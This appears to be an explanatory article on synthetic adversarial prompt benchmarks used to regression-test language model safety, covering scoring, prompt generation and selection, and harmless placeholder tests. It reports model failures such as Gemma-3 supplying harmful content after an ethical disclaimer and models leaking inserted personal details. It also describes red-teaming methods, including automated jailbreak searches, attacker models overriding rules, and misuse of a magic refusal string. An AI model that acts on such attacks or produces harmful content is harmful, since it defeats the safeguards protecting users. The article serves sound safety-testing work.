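# Synthetic Adversarial Prompt Benchmarks for Safety Regression Testing: Purpose and Limits

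## What is a synthetic adversarial prompt benchmark, and what does regression testing mean?

A synthetic adversarial prompt benchmark is a collection of hostile test inputs for a language model, written by another model, a template or a program rather than by real users. In regression testing, developers rerun the collection whenever they change the model or the protections around it, and compare the results with earlier ones to see whether safeguards that used to hold still do. A safeguard is anything that keeps the system to its rules, such as training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, or a filter that blocks certain outputs. A benchmark can use placeholder prompts, which replace dangerous content with harmless content so that neither the prompt nor the answer can do harm, but the best-known public collections contain real harmful requests. The method takes its name and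 most of its logic from software engineering, and some of that logic fits language models badly.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to move its customer assistant from version A of a model to version B. It keeps a file of 500 adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make the model break a rule, such as the rule against showing one customer's records to another. A script sends all 500 prompts to both versions under the same settings and stores the responses. A judge, which can be a person, a pattern-matching program, or another language model, labels each response as breaking or keeping the rule. Responses that keep the rule are often refusals, but a safe partial answer can keep it too.

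Suppose the judge finds 10 rule-breaking responses from version A and 15 from version B. The attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts whose responses break the rule, has risen from 2% to 3%. More results may have changed than those totals show, because version B might have fixed 8 of the 10 old failures and failed on 13 prompts that version A handled. Someone reads those 13 responses, decides how serious the failures are, and releases version B or holds it back. If the failures are real and persistent, the company has found a safety regression, meaning that a safeguard that worked in one version works less well in a later one. The 500 prompts and their stored results are the company's regression suite.

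Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the harmful behaviour under test, *g* is the attack method that produces the *N* prompts *x*, *f* is the model, and *T* is the length of the response. The judge *c* returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. HarmBench uses the formula to compare attacks and to compare models. In a regression run, the prompts, the judge and the response length stay fixed, so only *f* differs between the two scores.

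The movement behind the totals has its own measure. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language model systems safely, defines behavioural drift between consecutive versions as the probability that a request gets a different outcome from each. On a regression suite the estimate is a simple fraction:

$$\text{drift}\approx\frac{\text{prompts whose outcome changed}}{\text{prompts tested}}$$

An outcome here is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, abstaining, escalating it to a person or authorising an action. The same calculation works on a judge's labels. In the example, 21 of 500 labels flipped, a drift of 4.2%, while the attack success rate rose by one percentage point. Drift isn't necessarily a failure, since an update may improve outcomes, but it identifies the requests that need inspection. It misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays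 the same, so *RADE* also scores the content.

### The model and the deployed system

Customers use version A only as part of a product, in which the company combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), input and output filters, and often tools such as database search or email. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, such as safety training, from system-level defences outside the model, such as filters. They count the system prompt as a model-level defence, which shows that the boundary is partly a convention. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides the product into three layers: guardrails and policy checks, the components that assemble prompts and retrieve documents, and the surrounding application with its interface and logs.

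A score applies only to the configuration that was tested, such as the bare model or the whole product. If version B refuses harmful requests less often but an output filter blocks the additional harmful answers, a test of the bare model will show a regression while a test of the whole product will show no change. If someone later loosens the filter because it blocks too many harmless answers, the failures will appear in the product even though the model hasn't changed. Failures can be more serious when the model has tools, because it can then take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text.

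### Regression testing in ordinary software

SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, describes regression testing as selective retesting to confirm that modifications have had no unintended effects. In practice, a team shows that the software still passes the tests it passed before. This is necessary because small changes in one part of a system often cause problems in distant parts, an old observation repeated in *Chapter 13* of a Cambridge textbook on software testing. According to the same chapter, regression tests must be automated, and a team that keeps every test will end up with a suite too slow to run as often as the software changes.

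The definition of regression testing in the international testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which imbus' glossary entry *regression testing* reproduces, covers changes to the environment in which the tested item operates as well as changes to the code. The inclusion of environment changes is important for language models.

An ordinary regression test needs an oracle, the person or mechanism that decides whether the program behaved correctly. The oracle for a function that computes sales tax is trivial because each price has one right answer, so a single failure points to a fault. SWEBOK also describes back-to-back testing, in which testers give two variants of a program the same inputs and analyse the discrepancies. The run with versions A and B closely resembles this method.

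### What changes when the software is a language model

Most adversarial prompts have no single correct output, because a model can decline a request in thousands of wordings, all of which may be acceptable. The judge therefore serves as the oracle, checking whether the response has a given property instead of whether it matches stored text. Zhou compares each new configuration with an earlier baseline in this way, looking for breaches of constraints such as weakened refusals or increased leakage of sensitive data.

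The outputs also vary between runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of weighted candidates. Turning this randomness off does not remove all the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the token probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may run on different hardware. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. Their trial was small and manual, but it suggests that a single pass or fail is weak evidence.

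A regression test also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied how well five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models recognised toxic comments, treating each pair of models as a possible update. About 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over an update. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction still became wrong. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. These models are long out of date and the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but they show that average accuracy can rise while performance worsens on the data that matters most for safety.

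Ma and colleagues conclude that a language model regression test should cover a slice of related cases and fail only when the slice's score moves past a threshold. That seems right for classifying comments but is probably incomplete for safety, where one newly failing prompt about leaked medical records may matter more than a two-point shift across a slice. The hypothetical release rules in Chishti and colleagues combine the two approaches, requiring a 95% pass rate for one category of test and allowing no security violations in another.

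### Why one test is not enough

Developers retrain models, and customers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes, namely quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), distillation into another model, edits to the system prompt and further reinforcement learning. A change aimed at one behaviour can disturb another. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and others whose title reports that fine-tuning compromises the safety of aligned models even when users do not intend it. Accuracy can regress too. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared current code-writing models with candidate replacements and found that fine-tuning on data from several programming languages raised syntax errors by up to 12%.

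A system can change while its model stays the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act through tools, lists prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory policies and retrieved documents as parts that can change, and recommends versioning all of them. In three incidents in 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok served users of the platform X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

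Unannounced changes are the hardest for customers to handle because they don't know when one has happened. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, and tested whether the probabilities of the first output token had shifted. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. None of the providers they contacted gave details, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved models with openly downloadable weights, and none appeared on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software, so these shifts in behaviour do not necessarily reflect retrained models.

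A better-known example is disputed. One study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues present this as silent drift, but Chauvin and colleagues object that the study compared versions that were openly different. Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs is a stronger example. The bugs degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the interface that customers used, and one of them misrouted up to 16% of requests.

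### Where the benchmarks came from

Before 2022, people mostly wrote such test cases by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers called the method "one promising tool (among many needed)" and did not expect it to find every serious failure.

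AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a fixed list of 520 harmful instructions. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of its entries are near-identical to others, and a practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes many prompts that differ only superficially. The list is still widely used. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) used all 520 instructions to measure safety in a study of fine-tuning for role-play, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) includes the list among its benchmarks. In regression testing, the duplication means that a single weakness or fix can be counted many times in the score.

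HarmBench followed in 2024 and identified at least nine incompatible ways of evaluating automated attacks. Changing only the length of the responses could change an attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length and used 510 harmful behaviours to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. It is only partly synthetic, because people designed most of the behaviours and automated methods then turned them into prompts.

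In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. They report a trend towards fully synthetic data. Language models wrote 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 in full, and the model was most often a variant of GPT-3.5. Templates were used to generate 26 of the 144 datasets, many of which measure social bias rather than resistance to attack. People wrote about half of all the datasets by hand, and very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and models. Developers made little use of the collection. Of 29 leading model releases, 16 reported any safety results, and 11 of those 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

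Later work has extended the early benchmarks more than it has replaced them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) combined five benchmarks, including HarmBench, into one standard evaluation of 24 models. It includes a set that tests for over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests. *RedBench* merges 37 datasets into 29,362 prompts under a single scheme of risk categories. Older benchmarks may need repairs before they run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of their code repositories ran without modification. Repairing the code between two runs can change the score. At each update, *RADE* pairs the persistent regression set with a fresh one, combining a static benchmark, where the prompts stay the same, with a dynamic one, where new prompts serve the same purpose.

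### Change, failure and permission

A regression suite is best at detecting whether a system has changed, but cheaper tests can do this too. The one-letter test of Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, and it can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It cannot show whether the change made the system safer or more dangerous. Adversarial prompts can, but only for the rules and kinds of attack that the suite includes.

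A system can also fail in ways that nobody has written down yet. Zhou distinguishes exploration, in which testers or automated attackers look for new ways to break the system, from consolidation, in which a team turns the successful attacks into repeatable tests. A frozen suite covers only what past exploration found, so versions A and B could have the same labels on all 500 prompts and still share a serious weakness that none of the prompts tests.

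Someone has to decide whether the company may deploy version B, and be accountable for that decision. It depends on who will use the assistant, which tools it controls, what the law requires and which failures the company could fix afterwards, so a hospital and a games studio could reasonably make different decisions based on the same 3%. Zhou wants organisations to make clear who reviews the tests, for example a group independent of the developers, and to decide in advance which results block a release.

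## How are the adversarial prompts generated and selected?

A company can produce adversarial prompts by filling in templates, asking a language model to write new ones, or mutating existing ones by rewording them or changing their setting. These methods differ in cost, in how varied the prompts are, and in how sure the company can be that a safe system should refuse each request. Many benchmark builders generate far more prompts than they need and keep only some of them, and the selection rule alone can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

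### Templates, model-written prompts and mutations

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses all three methods in one system for generating tests of safety, security and privacy. Its privacy test uses templates. A program inserts invented names, phone numbers and other personal details into legal and medical documents, then attaches one of six tasks that might lead a model to reveal them. The program can check a response by searching for the details it inserted. New prompts take almost no effort to produce, because changing the random seed generates new details. Reusing a seed reproduces the same set.

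Templates also make controlled comparisons easy. The personal details stayed the same across the six tasks, yet the average leak rate over 24 models ranged from 14.9% on one task to 93.9% on another. The drawback is that templated prompts vary less. Deniz and colleagues generated each test several times and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure the distance from a typical prompt to its nearest neighbour in another run. The distance was 0.19 for the templated privacy prompts and 0.41 for the model-written safety prompts.

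Model-written prompts vary more, but the way they are generated doesn't guarantee that each one is harmful. To check, two people independently labelled 200 of the SSP-Bench safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline. They agreed on 93.5%, and in most of the disputes one person chose borderline and the other unsafe. Agreement rises to 97.5% if borderline prompts count as ones that a model should refuse, so Deniz and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the labels are wrong enough to matter. In a file of 500 prompts, that would be 12 or 13 wrong labels, compared with the five extra failures that separated versions A and B in the earlier example. Both versions face the same wrong labels, so the errors distort the comparison less than these numbers suggest.

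Generating tests automatically takes less work than writing them by hand. Using *Bloom*, an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes test scenarios for a behaviour the researcher specifies, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) needed only a few days to design, refine and generate tests of four behaviours across 16 models.

A mutated prompt inherits the label of the original prompt if the rewording preserves its intent, which someone has to check. The variety of the mutations depends on the original prompts. Of the 1,768 safety prompts in SSP-Bench, 938 are mutations and a model wrote the other 830 from source material. The two groups produced similar model rankings. Deniz and colleagues compared each group's ranking with that of older refusal tests using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.735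 for the mutations and 0.732 for the rest. Mutation therefore seems good enough for ranking models, although the two groups may not expose the same weaknesses.

Automated attacks are a form of mutation that takes a lot of computation, because they search for a version of a request that gets past a particular model. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) run that search only once. They start from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, run eight existing attack methods against four small models, and pool the resulting prompts. Every later test reuses prompts from the pool, so testing another model only requires collecting and judging its responses.

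### How SSP-Bench builds its safety test

A model expands seed topics into narrower subtopics that it predicts will reach a target difficulty, skipping those covered in earlier rounds. For each subtopic, the system retrieves prompts from existing red-teaming collections and documented cases from the AIAAIC repository, a public record of AI incidents and controversies. The model then writes new prompts about the same kinds of harm. This grounding is meant to tie the label to something outside the models under test rather than to the generator's judgment.

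Each candidate must pass three checks. A scope check confirms that the prompt belongs in a safety test, a label check confirms that the source material supports the label, and a language model scores the prompt's quality. Prompts that pass go to a steering panel of three small models from different families. If the panel handles too many of them safely, the system tries to generate harder prompts in the next round, and if the panel handles too few safely, it tries to generate easier ones. After eight rounds, the pool held 4,656 candidates.

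A second, larger panel then answers every candidate. Let $p_c$ be the share of those models that respond acceptably to candidate $c$. Difficulty and separability are

$$f_{\text{diff}}(c)=1-p_c \qquad f_{\text{sep}}(c)=p_c(1-p_c)$$

In a panel of 24 models, an item that 12 models pass has a separability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. If 23 pass, it is 23/24 × 1/24, or about 0.04. Separability is proportional to the number of pairs of models in which one passes the item and the other fails. The item that 12 models pass separates 144 of the 276 pairs, and the item that 23 pass separates only 23.

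The system scores each candidate prompt on a weighted sum of difficulty, separability, diversity (distance from other selected prompts) and novelty (distance from existing benchmarks), with the largest weight on separability. It then selects prompts one at a time, taking the highest-scoring candidate that isn't too close to those already selected. The models used for selection are separate from the 24 ranked in the paper, so no model is ranked on prompts it helped to choose.

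To judge the finished benchmark, Deniz and colleagues repeat the whole process three times and compare the rankings:

$$\text{Stab}=\frac{1+\tau}{2} \qquad Q=\frac{2\cdot\text{Stab}\cdot\text{Disc}}{\text{Stab}+\text{Disc}}$$

Discrimination (Disc) is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point. The safety test has a stability of 0.966 and a discrimination of 0.942, for a combined quality *Q* of 0.954.

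That score somewhat overstates the benchmark's quality. The paper justifies the formula by arguing that *Q* falls close to zero if either part fails, but two unrelated rankings have a τ of 0 and so a stability of 0.5. With the same discrimination, *Q* would still be 0.65. Random selection from the same pool scored 0.896, so most of the quality was already in the pool before the selection step. The choice of steering panel also made little difference. When Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models with much stronger ones, the final rankings agreed at τ = 0.928.

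### What the new prompts found

Deniz and colleagues compared the new safety ranking with aiXamine, an existing leaderboard that averages nine fixed safety tests. The two rankings were uncorrelated (τ = −0.016). Seven of the nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two run its output through content-moderation classifiers. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. Deniz and colleagues call this problem construct mixing, because the average combines two properties that don't vary together. A regression suite that reports a single average could have the same problem.

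I would expect the size of this effect to vary a lot with the models compared.

For the ten models that aiXamine shares with HELM Safety, the average across all nine tests had a correlation of 0.467 with the new ranking. None of those ten is from the Qwen 3.5 family. The five Qwen 3.5 models took the bottom five places on the old leaderboard and places three to six on the new prompts. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models that often refuse give the classifiers little text to score, but don't explain why a short refusal should score badly.

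In the other headline result, the share of safe responses from Google's Gemma-3 models fell from 93.8% at 1 billion parameters to 85.5% at 27 billion, while the old leaderboard showed a drop of only 1.1 points. The larger model tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then supply the harmful content. Deniz and colleagues call this a regression, but it isn't one in the sense that matters for an update, because neither model replaced the other and so no safeguard stopped working between versions. The result does show that new prompts can reveal a gap that a saturated test misses.

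The absolute figures should also be read with caution. In an appendix table of the same paper, Gemma-3-27B is 13.5% safe under the same main judge, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A possible explanation is that the Gemma-3 models answered a different version of the prompt set, since their percentages in the cyber category fit a total of 118 prompts and those of the other models fit 151.

### Choosing prompts on which models disagree

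Suppose the company has a pool of 5,000 prompts, and every model on its selection panel handles 4,500 of them safely. Version A fails on 50 of the remaining 500 and version B on 75. Over the whole pool, the attack success rates are 1% and 1.5%. If the company drops the 4,500 easy prompts, the rates become 10% and 15%. The company can then find the same 25 extra failures by running a tenth as many prompts, which is the reason to select prompts on which models disagree. But the rates rose tenfold only because the company removed prompts, and neither pair of rates estimates how often customers will receive a harmful answer.

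Zhang and colleagues show how much prompt selection can change results on real models. Prompts drawn at random from their pool had an average attack success rate of 53.1% across ten models. Choosing the prompts that had succeeded against the most development models raised the rate to 81.8% on the same ten models. But the share of model pairs that the benchmark could tell apart with confidence fell from 86.7% to 71.1%, because prompts that succeed against nearly every model do little to distinguish them.

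Selecting prompts that defeat older models can also bias a comparison in favour of new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results for the new model on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The earlier models refuse less often on this set, as OpenAI expected, and the company warns that their results are "not representative" of real traffic. In that test, no attackers searched for GPT-6 Astra's own weak points, so part of its lead may come from how OpenAI built the set. A company comparing two versions should avoid using either one to choose the prompts.

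Selecting prompts on which models disagree also has a drawback for regression testing. QCRI, the Qatari institute where Deniz and colleagues work, maintains a live version of the safety test that filters out prompts every panel model refuses. Those prompts don't help rank the current models, but they test safeguards that work now and could fail in a later version, so a regression suite should keep a good number of them.

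The separability formula also can't distinguish a prompt that half the models consistently fail from one that every model fails at random about half the time. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that those with middling average scores varied most between runs. Running candidate prompts several times before selecting them would help remove those with erratic results.

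### Near-duplicates

Generated sets often repeat the same prompt in slightly different words. AdvBench is an extreme case. It contains the near-identical entries described earlier, and *Intent Laundering* found that only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique at a looser similarity threshold, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

Duplicates make a result look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checked a set of 200 questions and found 38 redundant ones, all from a single source. That left 162 effectively distinct questions, so a confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The correction is small here, but it would be much larger for a set like AdvBench.

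Repeated phrasing can also reveal which prompts are harmful. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which built training data for a safety filter in Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier work showing that synthetic safety data often phrase harmful examples as commands and safe ones as questions. A filter could then score well by recognising grammar instead of harm. *SEA-Guard* removed examples that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence, which cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The same check would work on a test set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts.

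Adding more prompts helps only up to a point. *SafetyFlow* (2025), an automated system for building safety benchmarks, tested prompt sets of different sizes on four models. Small sets exaggerated the differences between models and gave unstable results, while very large ones mostly added redundancy. The final benchmark has about 22,500 prompts, far more than most companies would want to run after every change.

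### The influence of the model that writes the prompts

A generated test can favour the model that generated it, a problem that *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) calls test-set self-bias. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it by dividing each model's score by the average score of seven models. Models' relative scores were higher on tests they had written themselves than on human-written tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Most of the bias came from wrong answers in the answer key, which the model that wrote them tends to repeat when it takes the test. Adversarial prompts have no such key, so the bias is probably smaller for them unless the same model also acts as judge.

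For safety prompts, the larger problem seems to be that some generators write much harder tests than others. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 300 harmful items written by people and 300 from each of three generator models. The table shows the highest attack success rate against each model on the Chinese items, across several prompt formats.

| Target model | Written by people | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written by Qwen3-Max | Written by GPT-5 |
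|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 57.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 65.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-5 found its own prompts difficult, although it did better on them than the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4 comes from a different developer than any of the generators, and its rate ranged from 5.7% to 99.7% depending on which model wrote the prompts. If a company upgraded its prompt-writing model between two tests, the score could easily change even if the assistant had not.

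The generator also affects a test's content. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write scenarios for testing political bias, the questions' political slant varied with the model and with whether it could search the web. Mixing generators helps. Yuan and colleagues combined tests from several models, had the models reword and correct one another's questions, and gave less weight to the more biased tests. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, though none of those benchmarks tested safety. Zhang and colleagues found little bias towards the models they used for development. When they removed the Llama or the Gemma family and rebuilt the benchmark, the attack success rates of related models changed by at most 1.6 points.

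### Missing languages and users

Zhang and colleagues worked only in English, and all the sample prompts in the SSP-Bench paper are in English too. No fixed correction can adjust English results for other languages, because the effect of language varies by model. When Chen and colleagues translated their human-written items from Chinese into English, the peak attack success rate rose from 72.3% to 96.7% for DeepSeek-chat-V3.2 but fell from 39.0% to 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average across all the models differed by only 0.6 points, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that language hardly matters.

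Generated prompts also miss some styles of use. The sample instructions for the SSP-Bench safety generator limit prompts to one to three sentences and fewer than 500 characters, on the grounds that real users write concisely. Many do, but others paste in long documents or reveal what they want over a long conversation. OpenAI tests long conversations separately, using ones about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message shows harmful intent. A company can find some of these gaps by comparing its test prompts with a sample of its own traffic, and prompts written by experts can fill others.

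### Frozen sets and fresh prompts

A frozen set gives versions A and B identical prompts, so the company can trace a changed result to a particular prompt and read both responses. But models may learn the prompts, especially once they are public, and developers may tune a system until it passes. Fresh prompts resist this but add a new source of variation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing. A frozen set needs only test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs of the same test. Comparisons across fresh sets also need parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of a test that should measure the same thing.

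Evidence from parallel forms suggests that model rankings are fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of the original prompts, the new ranking of ten models agreed with the old one at τ = 0.822, meaning 4 of the 45 pairs changed order. The three runs of the SSP-Bench safety test agreed at about 0.93. But the SSP-Bench models ranged from 51.7% to 99.4% safe, and ranking such different models consistently is much easier than detecting a one-point change between two versions of the same assistant.

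New prompts will also resemble the training data if they come from an attacker that the developer has trained its model against. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed set from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends combining stable anchor prompts with refreshed hidden ones, dated releases and periodic human checks, though it notes that hidden prompts are harder for outsiders to audit. For the company with the customer assistant, the stable set could hold past failures, a sample of prompts that every version has passed, and some harder prompts. Before each release, the company would generate a fresh set and run the old and new versions of the assistant on both sets. It should record the generator's version, the seeds, the sources and the selection rule, as Gupta and colleagues advise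 for their own tool. Ideally, it should also generate several fresh sets, as they do, to see how much the score varies between them.

Suppose both versions fail on 2% of the frozen prompts, while on the fresh ones A fails on 6% and B on 9%. The useful comparison is 6% against 9%, because comparing B's 9% with A's 2% would attribute the effect of harder prompts to the new version. If the three-point gap holds up in further batches, the frozen set has probably missed a weakness, or someone has tuned version B to pass it. The company can then add the prompts that caused confirmed failures to the frozen set, give the set a new version number, and run one unchanged model on the old and new editions to measure how much the additions change the score.

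This plan requires access to version A, which a customer of a hosted model may lose when the provider retires it. Fresh prompts then have no baseline, but the company can still compare version B's responses to the frozen set with the stored responses from version A.

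## How can harmless placeholders stand in for dangerous content?

A tester can replace the dangerous part of an adversarial prompt with something harmless and treat that as forbidden. If the rule is never to write the word "teapot", a model can break it without hurting anyone. Testers can share such prompts freely, and they don't have to expose staff to dangerous text or store it in logs. Scoring often becomes exact too, because a program can search a response for "teapot" but can't reliably tell whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

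Real harmful prompts need more care than placeholders. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) released a multilingual safety dataset that includes such prompts, and users must accept a content warning and terms of use before downloading it. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh prompts on subjects including self-harm and violence, reports that the prompt writers took breaks and could avoid categories they found distressing.

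The drawback of harmless placeholders is that their results have to carry over to the dangerous content they replace. Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer assistant would give one customer's home address to another. It could test the assistant with a reserved test string, an arbitrary rule, a harmless subject that the model learns to refuse (such as teapots), dummy data, or a request with the word "address" removed. These test different parts of the system, and some are much closer than others to testing whether the assistant would reveal a real address.

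### Reserved test strings

Antivirus companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. Customers wanted to check that their scanners worked, but nobody could responsibly send them a virus. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. In the early 1990s, researchers produced a harmless test file for EICAR. It contains 68 characters and prints a short message when run, and most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus. Customers use it to check an installation, rehearse their response to an incident, or show colleagues what a warning looks like. EICAR also supplies copies inside one and two layers of compressed archive, to test how deeply a scanner searches nested files.

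*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the industry standards body AMTSO, explains that the test file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake". It doesn't prove that the scanner has the right settings or detects any real virus. Scanners recognise the file by matching its exact characters, but they find much real malware by analysing its structure and behaviour. A scanner could lose the ability to do this analysis and still flag the test file.

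Some testers tried to make their tests more realistic with virus simulators, which produced harmless imitations of real viruses. AMTSO rejects the idea behind these simulators, because there is no reason for a product that detects a virus to also detect an imitation of it. But antivirus makers added detection for the imitations, since testers would otherwise have marked their products down. A developer whose model loses points for answering harmless stand-ins would similarly have an incentive to make the model refuse them.

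Anthropic has offered a test string similar to the EICAR file. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that can stop Claude partway through an answer if they detect content that breaks Anthropic's policies. The customer's application then receives a refusal code but no message for the user, so it has to supply its own message and reset the conversation. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a string that triggered this response on demand, so developers could test how their applications handled it without writing a prompt that broke any policy.

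The company could send such a string to its assistant and check that the user sees a polite message and that the refusal appears in the logs. An application update could break either, so the test belongs in a regression suite. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns of one likely fault: a monitor that counts only errors will miss a refusal, because it arrives as a successful response. But the string triggers a refusal without testing detection, so the test would still pass if the classifier had stopped recognising requests for other people's addresses. It also doesn't cover refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text.

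Attackers can also misuse a reserved string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could place Anthropic's string in text that Claude would read could stop it from answering until someone removed the string from the conversation. Frichette reports that the string had stopped working by May 2026, and Anthropic's page no longer lists it. A regression suite that relied on it would have started to fail even though no safeguard had become weaker. In EICAR's case, many products labelled a virus as the harmless test file because it began with the same characters. EICAR tightened the definition in 2003 so that only blank characters may follow the original 68.

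### Arbitrary harmless rules

An arbitrary rule can serve as the placeholder. A company tells the assistant never to write "teapot", runs adversarial prompts designed to make it write the word, and has a program search the responses for it. This tests whether the assistant keeps a rule under pressure, without anyone having to agree on what counts as harm.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, use a harmless placeholder to find out why defences fail. They divide a defence into a definition of unsafe output and a mechanism that enforces it. When a model gives a harmful answer, either part could be at fault. To rule out a faulty definition, they count an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

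They then trained three small models to avoid the word "purple", using questions that invite it, such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue. Before training, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions, and after the more effective of two training methods they avoided it on all of them. An automated search then found text that cut this rate to 3.5% or less when added to the questions. Training on examples of such text brought the rate back to 100%, but a new search cut it to between 0% and 8.7%. A fixed set of prompts from the first search would have given the retrained models a perfect score even though they were still vulnerable to new prompts.

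The models are old and the attackers had full access to their weights, so these rates don't apply to current products. The method is still useful because, when the definition of a forbidden output is perfect, every failure must be a failure to enforce it. It also shows how a system can pass for an uninteresting reason. A filter that deletes every response containing "purple" solves the problem completely, but no filter that simple can recognise dangerous chemistry. If the company's product passes the teapot test because of a word filter, the result doesn't show how the product would handle addresses.

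Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, built a larger test of this kind called RuLES. It has 14 scenarios containing 19 rules. Some rules forbid an output, such as a secret key, and others require a particular output. A few lines of code check each response, but they can miss a failure. If the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", the program records a pass, although a person would say that the model had revealed the password.

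The chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which their developers had trained on safety data, did significantly worse on RuLES than the untuned versions. Across the models, scores on the rules that forbid an output had zero or negative correlation with scores on general ability benchmarks. For those models, at least, obeying an arbitrary rule and refusing a harmful request seem to have been separate skills, so a regression in one might not have shown up in a test of the other.

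More recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that the two skills overlap. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the system and the developer take priority over those from users and tools. The training rules were trivial, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. An attacker model wrote messages to try to override each rule, and a Python program graded the responses. In some tasks, a harmless request only looked forbidden, and refusing it counted as a failure, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

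Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that code can't grade objectively, such as deciding whether an answer is harmful, but the training still carried over to real safety rules. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the model's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. It also resisted 88.2% of attempts by people who adapted their attacks, up from 63.8%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

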